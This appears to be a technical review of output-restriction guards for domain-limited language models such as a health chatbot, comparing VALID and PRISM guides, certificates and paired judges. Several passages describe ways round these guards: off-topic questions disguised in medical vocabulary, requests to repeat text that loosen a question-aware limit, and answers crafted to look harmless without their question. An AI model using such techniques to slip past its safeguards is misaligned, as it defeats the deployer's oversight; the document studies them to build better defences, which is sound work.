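| Guide's parameters | 10th percentile, 10% of proper answers refused | Median, 10% refused | 10th percentile, 20% refused | Median, 20% refused |
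|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 10⁻²⁹ | 10²⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁴³ |
| 60 million | 10⁻¹¹ | 10³⁵ | 10¹ | 10⁵⁷ |
| 184 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ |

At a false rejection rate of 10%, increasing the guide model from 27 to 60 million parameters made the median limit about 10¹¹ times tighter, but tripling its size from there made the limit slightly looser. The 60-million-parameter guide had the tightest median limit at every false rejection rate tested. Emde and colleagues suspect that the largest guide began to overfit, learning the details of its limited training data instead of general patterns.

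The largest guide did best at both rates at the 10th percentile, which describes the off-topic answers that are hardest to block. With the smallest guide, more than a tenth of off-topic answers still passed when the system refused a fifth of proper ones. The domain certificate, which depends on the loosest limit in the sample, also improved with size. A small guide therefore seems good enough for typical off-topic answers, while a larger one helps with the exceptions that an attacker would look for.

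Emde and colleagues say the overall evidence for larger guides is not strong. They tested no guide larger than 184 million parameters because large single-domain models are rare, and results from one would be of little use to a deployer with limited resources. Their largest guide took about two hours to train on eight high-end graphics processors.

### How much domain text it needs

Zhang and colleagues retrained VALID's guide on smaller subsets of PubMedQA, a collection of medical research questions and answers, and compared these guides with the published one, which was trained on all 200,000 examples. The table shows how well each guide judged answers written by Llama.

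| Medical examples | Proper answers refused | Out-of-domain answers refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.7% | 88.2% | 0.948 |
| 10,000 | 7.4% | 89.7% | 0.959 |
| 15,000 | 7.0% | 90.7% | 0.966 |
| 20,000 | 8.7% | 91.4% | 0.964 |
| 200,000 | 9.4% | 90.5% | 0.959 |

The guide trained on 200,000 examples did no better than the one trained on 20,000, and training on 5,000 gave similar results. On existing answers from the collections, the guide with the most data caught 92.4% of off-topic answers, while the others caught about 96%.

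Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained from scratch needs far more data before it improves steadily. But the figures are at least as consistent with the opposing view, that medicine is so easy to tell apart from general conversation that a few thousand examples are enough and more will not help.

The best value of the threshold k fell from 7.8 with 5,000 examples to 3.7 with 200,000, so the guide became much better at predicting medical answers. But the median constriction ratio hardly changed between 15,000 and 200,000 examples, so the guide must have become better at predicting off-topic answers too. Much of what it learned from the extra data was probably ordinary English, which tax advice and medical advice share.

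### Medical answers that a narrow guide rejects

A guide trained on only one kind of medical text may also give low likelihoods to other kinds. Emde and colleagues found this when they applied their guide, trained on PubMedQA, to the medical parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For example, the correct answer to one question is that Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder, can cause ophthalmoplegia, a paralysis of the eye muscles. That statement is medical, but it does not read like a conclusion from a research article.

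The guide gave many of these exam answers likelihoods similar to those of PubMedQA's answers. The likelihoods of others fell well into the range of general knowledge answers, and the system often refused those. Emde and colleagues believe that training the guide on exam questions as well would improve the results considerably.

For a health service, this weakness is more serious than the guide's small size. Advice to the parent of a feverish child doesn't read like a research article either, so the service would have to train the guide on text that resembles its own answers. A new service has little such text. A pretrained model should help because its training data already includes medical advice in many styles.

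Older evidence suggests that pretraining helps a model recognise unfamiliar text. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models, with several older designs. The pretrained models were better at detecting examples unlike their training data, while many of the older ones did worse than chance. However, the models differed in design as well as pretraining, and VALID's guide is itself a transformer, so the result supports Zhang and colleagues only loosely.

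### Why a ready-made model fails as a guide

The simplest way to get a guide with broad knowledge is to download an existing general model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and didn't train it further. Its AUROC on existing answers was 0.29, far worse than guessing. When a medical answer was paired with an off-topic one, the medical answer was rated more off-topic about 71% of the time. The system caught only 20% of out-of-domain answers.

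When the generalist model and the guide have both been trained on most of the web, both predict tax advice well, so the subject of the answer largely cancels out of VALID's ratio. The ratio then depends mostly on how much the question helps the generalist model predict the answer, and on how much better the large generalist is than the small guide at predicting that kind of text. A small general model probably predicts everyday conversation almost as well as a large one but falls further behind on medical research. That would explain why the score ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

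But a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task still contains the information needed to tell subjects apart. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measured distances between such a model's internal representations of different texts. These distances separated one domain from others almost perfectly, and did so better than distances measured after fine-tuning.

A pretrained model can also learn to distinguish domain text from off-topic text well when it is fine-tuned on domain text alone. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, who compared a general Llama model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, used no off-topic examples for training in their main experiments. Besides the easy comparison of newsgroup posts with film reviews, they tested requests to digital assistants, where the off-topic requests were closer to the domain. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.99 on two such collections and 0.92 on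 a third, CLINC150. However, the two models started out identical and neither received a separate prompt, so the scores do not carry over directly to VALID.

### PRISM's four ways of training the guide

PRISM trains Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 medical answers from PubMedQA and about 20,000 out-of-domain answers. The out-of-domain answers come in roughly equal parts from SQuAD's general knowledge questions, real conversations with ChatGPT, and a larger Llama model's answers to synthetic requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that off-topic text is easy to collect, since a deployer can take general conversations and remove those about medicine. They used VALID's own guide to remove medical text from the synthetic answers. They prepared the test answers the same way, which should make the synthetic part of the test easier for VALID.

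They compared four training objectives. In the formulas below, avg_in is an average over medical answers, avg_out is an average over off-topic answers, and log is the natural logarithm. R(y) is the likelihood that the reference model, a fixed copy of the guide from before training, gives to an answer y.

**Gradient ascent** raises the likelihood of medical answers and lowers that of off-topic ones. Training minimises

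−avg_in[log G(y)] + avg_out[log G(y)].

The first term is the ordinary objective for training a language model, and the second is the same objective with its sign reversed. Researchers first used the second term for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data. This term has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it further by making tax advice less likely, however unlikely that advice already is.

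**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** replaces the second term with one that levels off:

−avg_in[log G(y)] + (2/β) × avg_out[log(1 + (G(y)/R(y))^β)].

At the start of training, G(y) equals R(y), and the pressure to lower an off-topic answer's likelihood is the same as in gradient ascent. The pressure weakens as the likelihood falls. With β = 0.1, it is down to about 0.2% of its initial strength once the answer is 10³⁰ times less likely under the guide than under the reference. This prevents the guide from drifting so far that it loses its command of language.

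**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which Yunis and colleagues used to train a model to refuse, works here on random pairs of answers. One answer, y_in, is medical and the other, y_out, is off-topic. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(β × [log(G(y_in)/R(y_in)) − log(G(y_out)/R(y_out))]),

where σ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity in square brackets is the gap that training has opened between the two answers. DPO rewards only this gap, so the guide may lower the likelihood of medical answers too, provided that the off-topic ones fall further.

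**Binary classification** gives up likelihoods altogether. Zhang and colleagues attach a new output to the model, which computes a single score s(y) for a whole answer. With z = 1 for medical answers and z = 0 for off-topic ones, the standard objective for such a classifier is to minimise the average of

−[z × log σ(s(y)) + (1 − z) × log(1 − σ(s(y)))].

The first part penalises low scores for medical answers, and the second penalises high scores for off-topic ones. The classifier's scores do not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so a certificate based on them lacks the one advantage that a true probability would give it.

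### Results on ordinary off-topic answers

Zhang and colleagues usually use "false positive" to mean a proper answer that the system refuses, but once they use it to mean an off-topic answer that the system accepts. The tables here all give refusal rates. The first test used new answers from the same sources as the training data, then Llama's own answers to the same questions.

| Guide | Proper refused, existing answers | Out-of-domain refused, existing answers | Proper refused, Llama's answers | Out-of-domain refused, Llama's answers |
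|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 3.1% | 19.6% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 4.1% | 96.4% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 2.7% | 92.4% | 9.4% | 90.5% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 1.6% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 97.6% |
| PRISM, NPO | 1.2% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| PRISM, DPO | 1.6% | 97.5% | 5.8% | 95.0% |
| PRISM, classifier | 0.1% | 100% | 8.6% | 98.5% |

The classifier was almost perfect on existing answers. On answers written by Llama, which are what a deployed system would judge, it wrongly refused 8.6% of the proper ones, about as many as VALID. Gradient ascent did best on the Llama answers. If a health chatbot received 10,000 requests, 5% of them off-topic, then at these rates gradient ascent would wrongly refuse about 295 patients and let through about 12 off-topic answers, compared with 893 and 48 for VALID's published guide.

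The next tests used LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations that were not used in training, with the medical conversations removed. The F1 score combines precision and the out-of-domain rejection rate.

| Guide | LMSYS-Chat, F1 | WildChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 0.918 | 0.953 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 0.916 | 0.968 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.982 | 0.987 |
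| PRISM, NPO | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| PRISM, classifier | 0.994 | 0.994 |

Zhang and colleagues say that PRISM's variants consistently outperform VALID, which is true on LMSYS-Chat but not on WildChat, where the published VALID guide beat DPO and nearly matched NPO. In a separate test with Shakespeare's plays as the domain, DPO also did slightly worse than VALID, while gradient ascent and the classifier were almost perfect.

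PRISM's guides were not trained on the two collections, but their training data included the same kind of text. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a third of the off-topic training data came from conversations with ChatGPT. In earlier tests of classifiers and of refusal training, performance fell when the off-topic requests were of a kind missing from training. PRISM's results on the two collections do not show that it avoids this problem.

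Another concern is that the guide may have learned to recognise machine-written text. Human researchers wrote PubMedQA's answers, whereas language models wrote the chatbot answers in both new collections and about two thirds of the off-topic training answers. The two kinds of writing are easy to separate. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that, in nine language models without fine-tuning, a simple measure of internal activity distinguished each model's own output from human text with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99.

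The classifier's results are consistent with this. Its false rejection rate rose from 0.1% to 8.6% when Llama wrote the medical answers. It still accepted more than 90% of them, so it cannot be relying on authorship alone. VALID's rate also rose, although its guide never trained on off-topic text, so part of the increase must have another cause.

### How strongly to hold the guide to its starting point

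DPO and NPO did worse than gradient ascent in several tests, and Zhang and colleagues think the reference model may be the cause. For DPO, they varied β, which controls how soon the training pressure fades, and measured the effect on existing answers. The last column gives the median constriction ratio as a logarithm.

| β | Proper answers refused | Out-of-domain answers refused | Median constriction, log |
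|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.7% | 99.2% | 892 |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 99.6% | 806 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 97.5% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 78.5% | 9 |

The formula explains much of this pattern. Further DPO training gains little once β times the gap reaches about 5. With β = 0.5, that happens when the off-topic answer has become only about 22,000 times less likely relative to the medical one, a small change for a long answer. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 10²², and with β = 0.001 it is about 10²¹⁷⁰. A small β therefore lets training make off-topic answers much less likely.

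Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between tight limits and accurate decisions, but it appears only below 0.1, since going from 0.5 to 0.1 improved everything. Going from 0.1 to 0.001 made the limits far tighter and caught slightly more off-topic answers, but more than doubled the false rejection rate. The main experiments used 0.1. A deployer who cares mostly about certificates would choose a smaller value, and the comparison with gradient ascent would then look less one-sided.

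### Smaller pretrained guides

A pretrained guide can be smaller than Llama and come from another developer. Zhang and colleagues repeated the first test with Qwen3-0.6B, which has about half as many parameters. As a classifier, it was still almost perfect on existing answers. With gradient ascent, it caught 98.4% of off-topic answers, but its false rejection rate was 10.4%, compared with 1.6% for Llama. They conclude that PRISM is robust to the choice of guide, but these figures support that conclusion much better for the classifier than for gradient ascent.

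Models that judge from instructions alone seem to need to be larger than models trained for the task. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested models without task-specific training on sorting requests into law, finance and health and rejecting the rest. Gemma 3 scored 8 out of 100 with 270 million parameters, 42 with 1 billion and 96 with 12 billion. The 27-billion-parameter version scored less than half a point higher. The small models seem to have struggled mainly to give one of the four permitted labels, rather than lacking knowledge of the subjects. Training removes that difficulty, which helps to explain why a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters can work well.

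*TRACE* (2026) compared families of safety classifiers and found that, even after training, those built on larger models were consistently better at detecting harmful content than smaller ones in the same family. Harm is often harder to recognise than a change of subject, so this finding may matter more for the difficult cases below than for ordinary tax questions.

### Maths questions in medical stories

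While examining VALID's errors, Zhang and colleagues noticed that its published guide often accepted answers to maths questions. It refused 94.3% of the answers to 900 plain maths questions, and it also refused 6.4% of proper medical answers. All four PRISM variants refused at least 99.7% of the maths answers and fewer than 1% of the medical ones.

They then had Llama write 100 maths questions disguised as medical stories, such as dose calculations for an imaginary patient.

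| Guide | Proper answers refused | Disguised maths refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 28.3% | 88% | 0.37 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 17.1% | 86% | 0.48 |
| PRISM, DPO | 4.3% | 99% | 0.82 |
| PRISM, NPO | 2.5% | 99% | 0.88 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | about 0.6% | 100% | 0.97 |
| PRISM, classifier | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

VALID's published guide refused 86 of the 100 disguised maths answers, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that the disguise easily gets past VALID. The F1 score was only 0.48 because the test contained about ten times as many medical answers as maths answers, so the 171 wrongful refusals outnumbered the 86 correct ones. With equal numbers of each and the same error rates, the score would have been about 0.85. VALID's main weakness in this test was that it had to refuse 17% of the proper medical answers to catch the maths.

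The choice of thresholds also makes the results look better than a deployer could expect. Zhang and colleagues say they chose each threshold on separate validation answers and then kept it fixed, but the thresholds they list differ from test to test, and they appear to have picked the best one for each. The classifier's threshold, for example, was −1.1 for plain maths and 12.8 for disguised maths. A deployer has to use one threshold for every answer, because they can't know which kind of off-topic question will come next.

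Some of these questions probably also fall within a health service's domain. A parent may well ask how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms, and the chatbot should probably either answer or explain whom to ask. A guide that rejects every medical calculation has learned the boundary in its training data, which may differ from the one the deployer wants.

The difference between a change of style and a change of content helps explain VALID's difficulty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two kinds of detectors, neither trained on off-topic examples. One used the per-token likelihood from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the other used the confidence of a classifier trained to sort texts within the domain.

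The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.99 and the classifier's confidence 0.58 when the domain was short film reviews and the other texts were reviews of businesses. The classifier did better, at 0.79 to the likelihood's 0.60, on news articles from a single website, where five subjects were the domain and all others were off-topic. A likelihood depends on everything about a text, including its style, so a difference in subject affects it less when the style stays the same. VALID's ratio should be better than a plain likelihood, but it has the same problem with disguised maths, and would have it with a question about sick pay if the chatbot answered in the same tone as its health advice.

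### False medical claims

The hardest test used answers that were on-topic but wrong. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to questions in PubMedQA and had Llama write convincing explanations for the false versions. The guide had to reject the false answers and accept the true ones.

| Guide | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 0.80 | 0.64 |
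| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| PRISM, classifier | 0.92 | 0.80 |

More data improved VALID's results here, as it had with the disguised maths. The untrained Llama, though useless for judging subject, scored higher than both VALID guides. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training from scratch on limited data weakens a guide's semantic and factual knowledge. They also suggest that gradient ascent, which scored slightly below the untrained model, may damage some of the knowledge from pretraining.

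A simpler explanation for at least part of these scores is who wrote the answers. Llama wrote the false explanations, while the true answers presumably came from PubMedQA's human authors. The generalist model is also a Llama model, so it probably assigns high likelihoods to text from its own family. That raises the ratio L(y | x)/G(y) for the false answers, and a high ratio leads to refusal. The classifier could have had a similar advantage, because the off-topic answers it learned to reject were mostly machine-written. A fair test would have Llama write explanations for the true answers too.

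Even a fair test would measure something different from domain restriction, since a false claim about a child's fever is still in-domain, and a model that judges only the subject should accept it. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may be unable to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, and that VALID can therefore block a model's answers on unwanted subjects but probably cannot make it truthful.

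Likelihood is also a poor tool for this purpose. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tests it on sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first by changing a word to its opposite. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.045, meaning that these pairs almost always scored as more familiar than ordinary ones. The second sentence repeats most of the first, and repetition makes text easy to predict. A false medical claim that closely follows the wording of a true one could score as familiar for the same reason.

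### Pretraining or extra examples

PRISM's guides did better than VALID's in most of these tests, but they differ in at least two ways: PRISM's start from a pretrained model, and they learn from off-topic examples as well as medical ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute VALID's shortcomings to its limited training from scratch, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

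| | Medical examples only | Medical and off-topic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | VALID | Not tested |
| Pretrained | Not tested | PRISM |

The guides also differ in size, with 184 million parameters for VALID's published guide and about a billion for PRISM's.

Experiments suggest that, for detecting spam, examples of what to reject help more than pretraining. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of a Llama model on legitimate text messages only. The ratio between the original model and this copy detected spam with an AUROC of 0.87. They then fine-tuned a second copy on spam and compared the two tuned models, which raised the AUROC to 1.00. Both comparisons used the same pretrained model, so the gain came from the spam examples. A support vector machine, a simple classifier with no pretraining, scored 0.997 when its training data included spam.

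Spam is an unusual case because its odd spelling makes it unlike most text. The experiments on newsgroup posts and requests to assistants show that pretraining with domain examples alone can also work well. Pretraining and examples to reject may strengthen each other. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a few examples to reject are especially helpful for pretrained models. In their image experiments, one example of each unwanted class raised the AUROC from 96% to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%.

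It also matters whether the guide is a language model or a classifier. PRISM's classifier had the best scores in most tests on existing answers, but gradient ascent was better on Llama's answers to medical questions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models fine-tuned to generate text generalise better when detecting unfamiliar inputs, because this fine-tuning resembles the original pretraining. This would favour gradient ascent for subjects missing from the training data, although nobody has compared the two variants on such subjects.

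An experiment with four guides of the same design and size would separate the effect of pretraining from that of off-topic examples. GPT-2 would be suitable, because VALID's guides use its design and OpenAI has published a pretrained version. Two guides would start from the pretrained weights and two from random ones. In each pair, one guide would learn from 20,000 medical answers and the other from the same answers plus 20,000 off-topic ones. Gradient ascent is the natural objective for this comparison, because without off-topic examples it reduces to the ordinary training that VALID uses.

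If a guide trained from scratch with off-topic examples performed as well as a pretrained guide with the same examples, Emde and colleagues would be right that a weak language model is enough, but wrong to leave out examples of what to reject. If the pretrained guide did just as well with medical examples alone, a health service would not need to guess which off-topic subjects to collect examples of. If only the combination worked well, the service would need a pretrained guide and off-topic examples.

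The test answers matter as much as the guides. Llama should write both the medical and the off-topic answers, so that a guide can't tell them apart by author. Each guide should keep one threshold throughout. The off-topic answers should cover subjects missing from training, including some close to medicine, such as sick pay. The medical answers should include plain advice to patients as well as summaries of research, because a guide with broader knowledge ought to refuse fewer of them.

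## Judging an answer with or without its question

The guides in VALID and PRISM score the answer alone, but some answers have no clear subject without the question. Better training of the guide cannot fix this. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year." That is right if the user asked how often a tax report is due, but off-topic and terrible advice if the user asked how often to shower. For a health chatbot, the same reply is a good answer about flu vaccination but off-topic if a landlord asked how often to declare rental income.

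The definition of a domain certificate doesn't allow for this case. It classifies every answer as wanted or forbidden regardless of the question, so the deployer has to choose one label for "Once a year". VALID's limit holds for every prompt only because the guide doesn't take the question as input, so the obvious correction, giving it the question, would undo that guarantee.

### What happens to the limit

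A guide that reads the prompt computes G(y | x) instead of G(y). The rest of the proof stays the same, and for each prompt x it gives

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y | x).

The right side now changes with x, and the user chooses x. A limit for every prompt has to use the worst case:

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × (largest value of G(y | x′) over all prompts x′).

Nobody can search every prompt for this largest value. It is probably high, because language models readily copy text from their prompts. The table uses the ten-token tax answer again, with k = 2 and one try. The guide's probabilities are invented.

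| What the guide reads before the answer | Guide's probability per token | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| "How do I declare rental income?" | 0.02 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| The same tax advice, with a request to repeat it | 0.5 | about 1,000, so no limit |

Suppose a user asks the generalist model to repeat the advice, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. If the guide is also given the request, the log ratio is only 0.85 bits per token, so the answer passes and the user receives it about 35% of the time. The answer fails if the guide is given no context, because the log ratio is then 6.5 bits per token.

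Giving the guide the question would help with ordinary requests. The medical threshold of 5.35 bits is probably so high partly because the generalist model is given the question and the guide is not, so a guide that had the question could work with a smaller k. But even at k = 0, the guide's own worst case would still be the limit. Consensus sampling and near access-freeness, whose reference models are also given the prompt, depend on the worst case in the same way.

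A compromise would be to show the guide only a label for the question. Suppose a program sorts each question into one of 20 kinds, such as questions about doses or about how often to do something. The deployer can then compute the worst case for any answer by taking the largest of 20 numbers, one for each label. An attacker could influence the label but could not pass any other text to the guide. However, a label would carry only a little of the context, and neither Emde and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such a guide.

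### Three kinds of difficult answer

Short answers are the most obvious difficulty, and the published tests include few of them. Emde and colleagues mostly left them out of the medical experiment, reasoning that modern language models tend to be wordy. Zhang and colleagues similarly filtered the same collection of general knowledge questions, removing medical topics and answers shorter than ten tokens, which cut it from about 98,200 examples to 5,800.

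The certificate is also weak for such answers. "Once a year." is about four tokens long, so the factor 2^(kN) is about 2.8 million at the medical threshold. The limit is below 1 only if the guide gives the answer a likelihood of less than one in 2.8 million.

A question within the domain can also get an answer that strays outside it. Asked about recovery from an operation, the chatbot might give sound advice and then drift into tax. A classifier that reads only the question cannot detect this. The guide might, but its test averages over the whole answer. In the earlier example, health text had a log ratio of 1 bit per token and tax text 3.3 bits. With a threshold of 2 bits, a 100-token answer could contain up to 43 tokens of tax advice and still pass. The deployer could also test each passage separately, though short passages give noisier scores and would cause more wrongful refusals.

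The third difficulty is a question from outside the domain that is phrased in the domain's vocabulary, such as a request for a "care plan" that helps a patient declare rental income. Reworded questions of this kind got past many of the models in OffTopicEval, and they could get past a question classifier too. The guide provides another chance to catch them, because useful tax advice has to mention tax. But if the answer keeps the medical framing, its score moves towards that of a proper answer, as happened with the disguised maths questions.

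The table summarises what each kind of judge could do and adds a case where the question and answer both belong to the domain but the answer does not match the question.

| Case | Reads the question only | Reads the answer only | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Once a year", about rental income | Can reject | Probably accepts | Can reject |
| Advice on recovery that drifts into tax | Accepts | Rejects if enough of it is about tax | Can reject |
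| Tax question in medical vocabulary | May accept | May accept | May accept |
| "Once a year", about a daily tablet | Accepts | Probably accepts | Can reject |

### Restating the question in the answer

Emde and colleagues suggest training the generalist model to be as explicit as possible, so that the reply about showering contains the word "shower". The health chatbot would then write "You need to declare rental income once a year", and the guide could recognise the subject without the question. This keeps the certificate because the guide still reads only the answer. Zhang and colleagues repeat the suggestion but expect it to solve only part of the problem.

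The restatement depends on the generalist model, which users can influence. A user can ask for a three-word reply, and VALID's proof does not guarantee that the model will refuse. The deployer could reject all very short answers, but some patients need only a short answer. The restatement can also repeat the question's disguised wording, such as "care plan", in the answer.

Restating the question may also cause more wrongful refusals. Words copied from the question are easy for the generalist model to predict but hard for a guide that has not seen the question. If a parent names a rare disease, the generalist model might give the name a probability of 0.9 when repeating it, while the guide gives it 0.01. That token alone has a log ratio of 6.5 bits. The deployer would have to train the guide on restated answers and set the threshold again.

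### Tests of judges that read both

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for dangerous weapons information. An earlier system used one classifier for the question and another for the answer alone. Testers found ways to get answers that looked harmless when read without their questions, so the researchers replaced both classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation.

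Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, less than half the rate. The counts are small enough that the difference could be luck, since the earlier rate would have produced only about four failures in the new system. The new system also used a larger model to read answers, which may explain some of the gain and made the system about 50% more expensive to run. Still, the result counts against the idea that a judge is safer if it never sees the attacker's text.

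Judging the question alone has the opposite fault of blocking requests that would have received an acceptable answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts. In the original collections, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Prompt and response labels agreed for 50.46% of the pairs, partly because the labels in some collections marked attempts to override instructions rather than requests for harm.

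Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts with their responses. When they withheld the responses in testing, four of the classifiers had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of what they blocked was safe. With the responses included, their precision was 0.58 to 0.64. The precision of the fifth, Llama Guard, rose from 0.07 to 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that a classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better than these did without the responses.

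The gap matters more for mixed messages, such as the parent's question about both a fever and pay, than for a plain tax question, which a health chatbot should decline anyway.

### Requiring two judges to agree

The health service could keep a guide that reads only the answer and add a classifier that reads only the question. An answer reaches the user only if both accept.

The certificate still holds with the classifier in place. If the classifier rejects the prompt x, the user's chance of receiving y is zero, and if it accepts, VALID runs as before. The chance is therefore at most 2^(kN) × T × G(y), even if an attacker gets past the classifier every time.

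The error rates change in opposite directions. The system wrongly refuses a proper request if either judge does, so its false rejection rate is at most the sum of the two rates. It misses an off-topic request only if both judges do, so its miss rate is at most the smaller of the two. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, also gives an exact formula for misses. If the judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of off-topic requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

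share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The smaller detector that Chua and colleagues trained could, for example, be paired with VALID's published medical guide. The detector missed 5% of invented off-topic messages and wrongly refused about 1% of proper ones. The guide missed 9.5% of off-topic answers written by Llama and refused 9.4% of proper answers. If 500 of 10,000 requests were off-topic, the detector alone would let through 25 of them and the guide alone about 48. The table shows the results for the pair.

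| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 0.4 | 3.0% | 15 |
| 0.71 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 25 |

The detector alone would wrongly refuse 95 patients, the guide alone 893, and the two together at most 988. Adding the detector to the guide would therefore cause few additional wrongful refusals, at most 95. Adding the guide to the detector could turn away up to 893 more patients to stop at most 25 off-topic answers, so at these rates only the certificate could justify adding it.

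The sum rule also lets the service divide a limit on wrongful refusals between the classifier and the guide. If the limit is 5%, the service could use conformal calibration to set the classifier's threshold for 1% and the guide's for 4%. The 5% limit holds however their mistakes overlap, under the usual assumption that new requests are exchangeable with the calibration set.

Misses are harder to predict, because judges often fail on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about two independent judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between more accurate models and between models from the same developer, so a second accurate judge from the same developer may catch few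 of the first one's misses.

Combining different kinds of judge can reduce the errors they share. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two language models that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions by AI agents. Both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When fixed rules were combined with one model, the errors were close to independent. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of judge too.

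A question classifier and an answer guide judge different texts, so they should miss fewer of the same ordinary requests. Disguised requests are the exception, because the same medical vocabulary can get past both. Suppose 3% of off-topic requests carry a disguise that works on every judge, and the misses on the rest are independent at the rates above. The pair then misses about 3.5% of off-topic requests, and under Eslamimehr's common-cause bound, adding more judges could not bring that below 3%. The 3% share describes ordinary traffic and would not apply to an attacker, who would send only disguised requests.

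There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on such judges completely. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters outside a model cannot always be relied on.

### Certificates that take the question into account

A context-aware certificate would forbid pairs of questions and answers instead of answers alone. "Once a year" could then be acceptable after a question about flu vaccination and forbidden after one about rental income. A fixed question classifier already gives a limit of zero for every pair whose question it rejects, but it is hard to know whether it rejects every possible wording of a tax question. VALID has a similar problem with untested answers, but an attacker has to get the generalist model to write those, whereas attackers write the questions themselves.

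In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described context-aware certification as future work. The closest later work, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), offers statistical guarantees. It proves limits for a fixed combination of generating model, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of user prompts. That distribution may include attacks and long conversations, but it must stay the same after certification. The guarantee would therefore lapse if the health service rewrote its system prompt or users found a new way to disguise their requests.

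*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) certifies two risks separately: answering a question that has no answer, and giving a wrong answer to one that does. A deployer could try the same division with off-topic questions and off-topic answers. The researchers repeated the procedure 100 times for each of four small models, dividing the data differently each time. On one dataset, at most 6% of the certificates they issued exceeded either limit on new examples. But they could issue a certificate in only 18 to 68 of the 100 runs, depending on the model, because no threshold passed the required checks in the other runs.

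## What restriction costs in lost answers and computing

A deployer can tighten any certificate by refusing more answers, so a strong limit is worth having only if the system can still do its job. Emde and colleagues argue that a restricted medical model can still do its job. Zhang and colleagues reran their main test with the same guide and lost more than half of the correct answers at a moderate limit and nearly all of them at a strict one.

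### Answers that are correct and accepted

The test is called PubMedQA@ε. It uses 1,000 items, each with background text from medical research, a question whose answer is yes, no or maybe, and a longer written answer. Emde and colleagues first choose the threshold k so that the loosest limit in a sample of out-of-domain answers equals ε. Each item then goes through two separate checks:

1. Llama, with no restriction, picks yes, no or maybe, and the researchers compare its choice with the correct label.
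2. VALID judges the written answer from the collection and accepts or rejects it.

An item counts only if Llama picked the right label and VALID accepted the written answer. Llama doesn't write the answer that VALID checks, so the score only roughly indicates how often a user would get a correct reply.

The table shows both sets of results. All the PRISM results come from the rerun.

| System | No restriction | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
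|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
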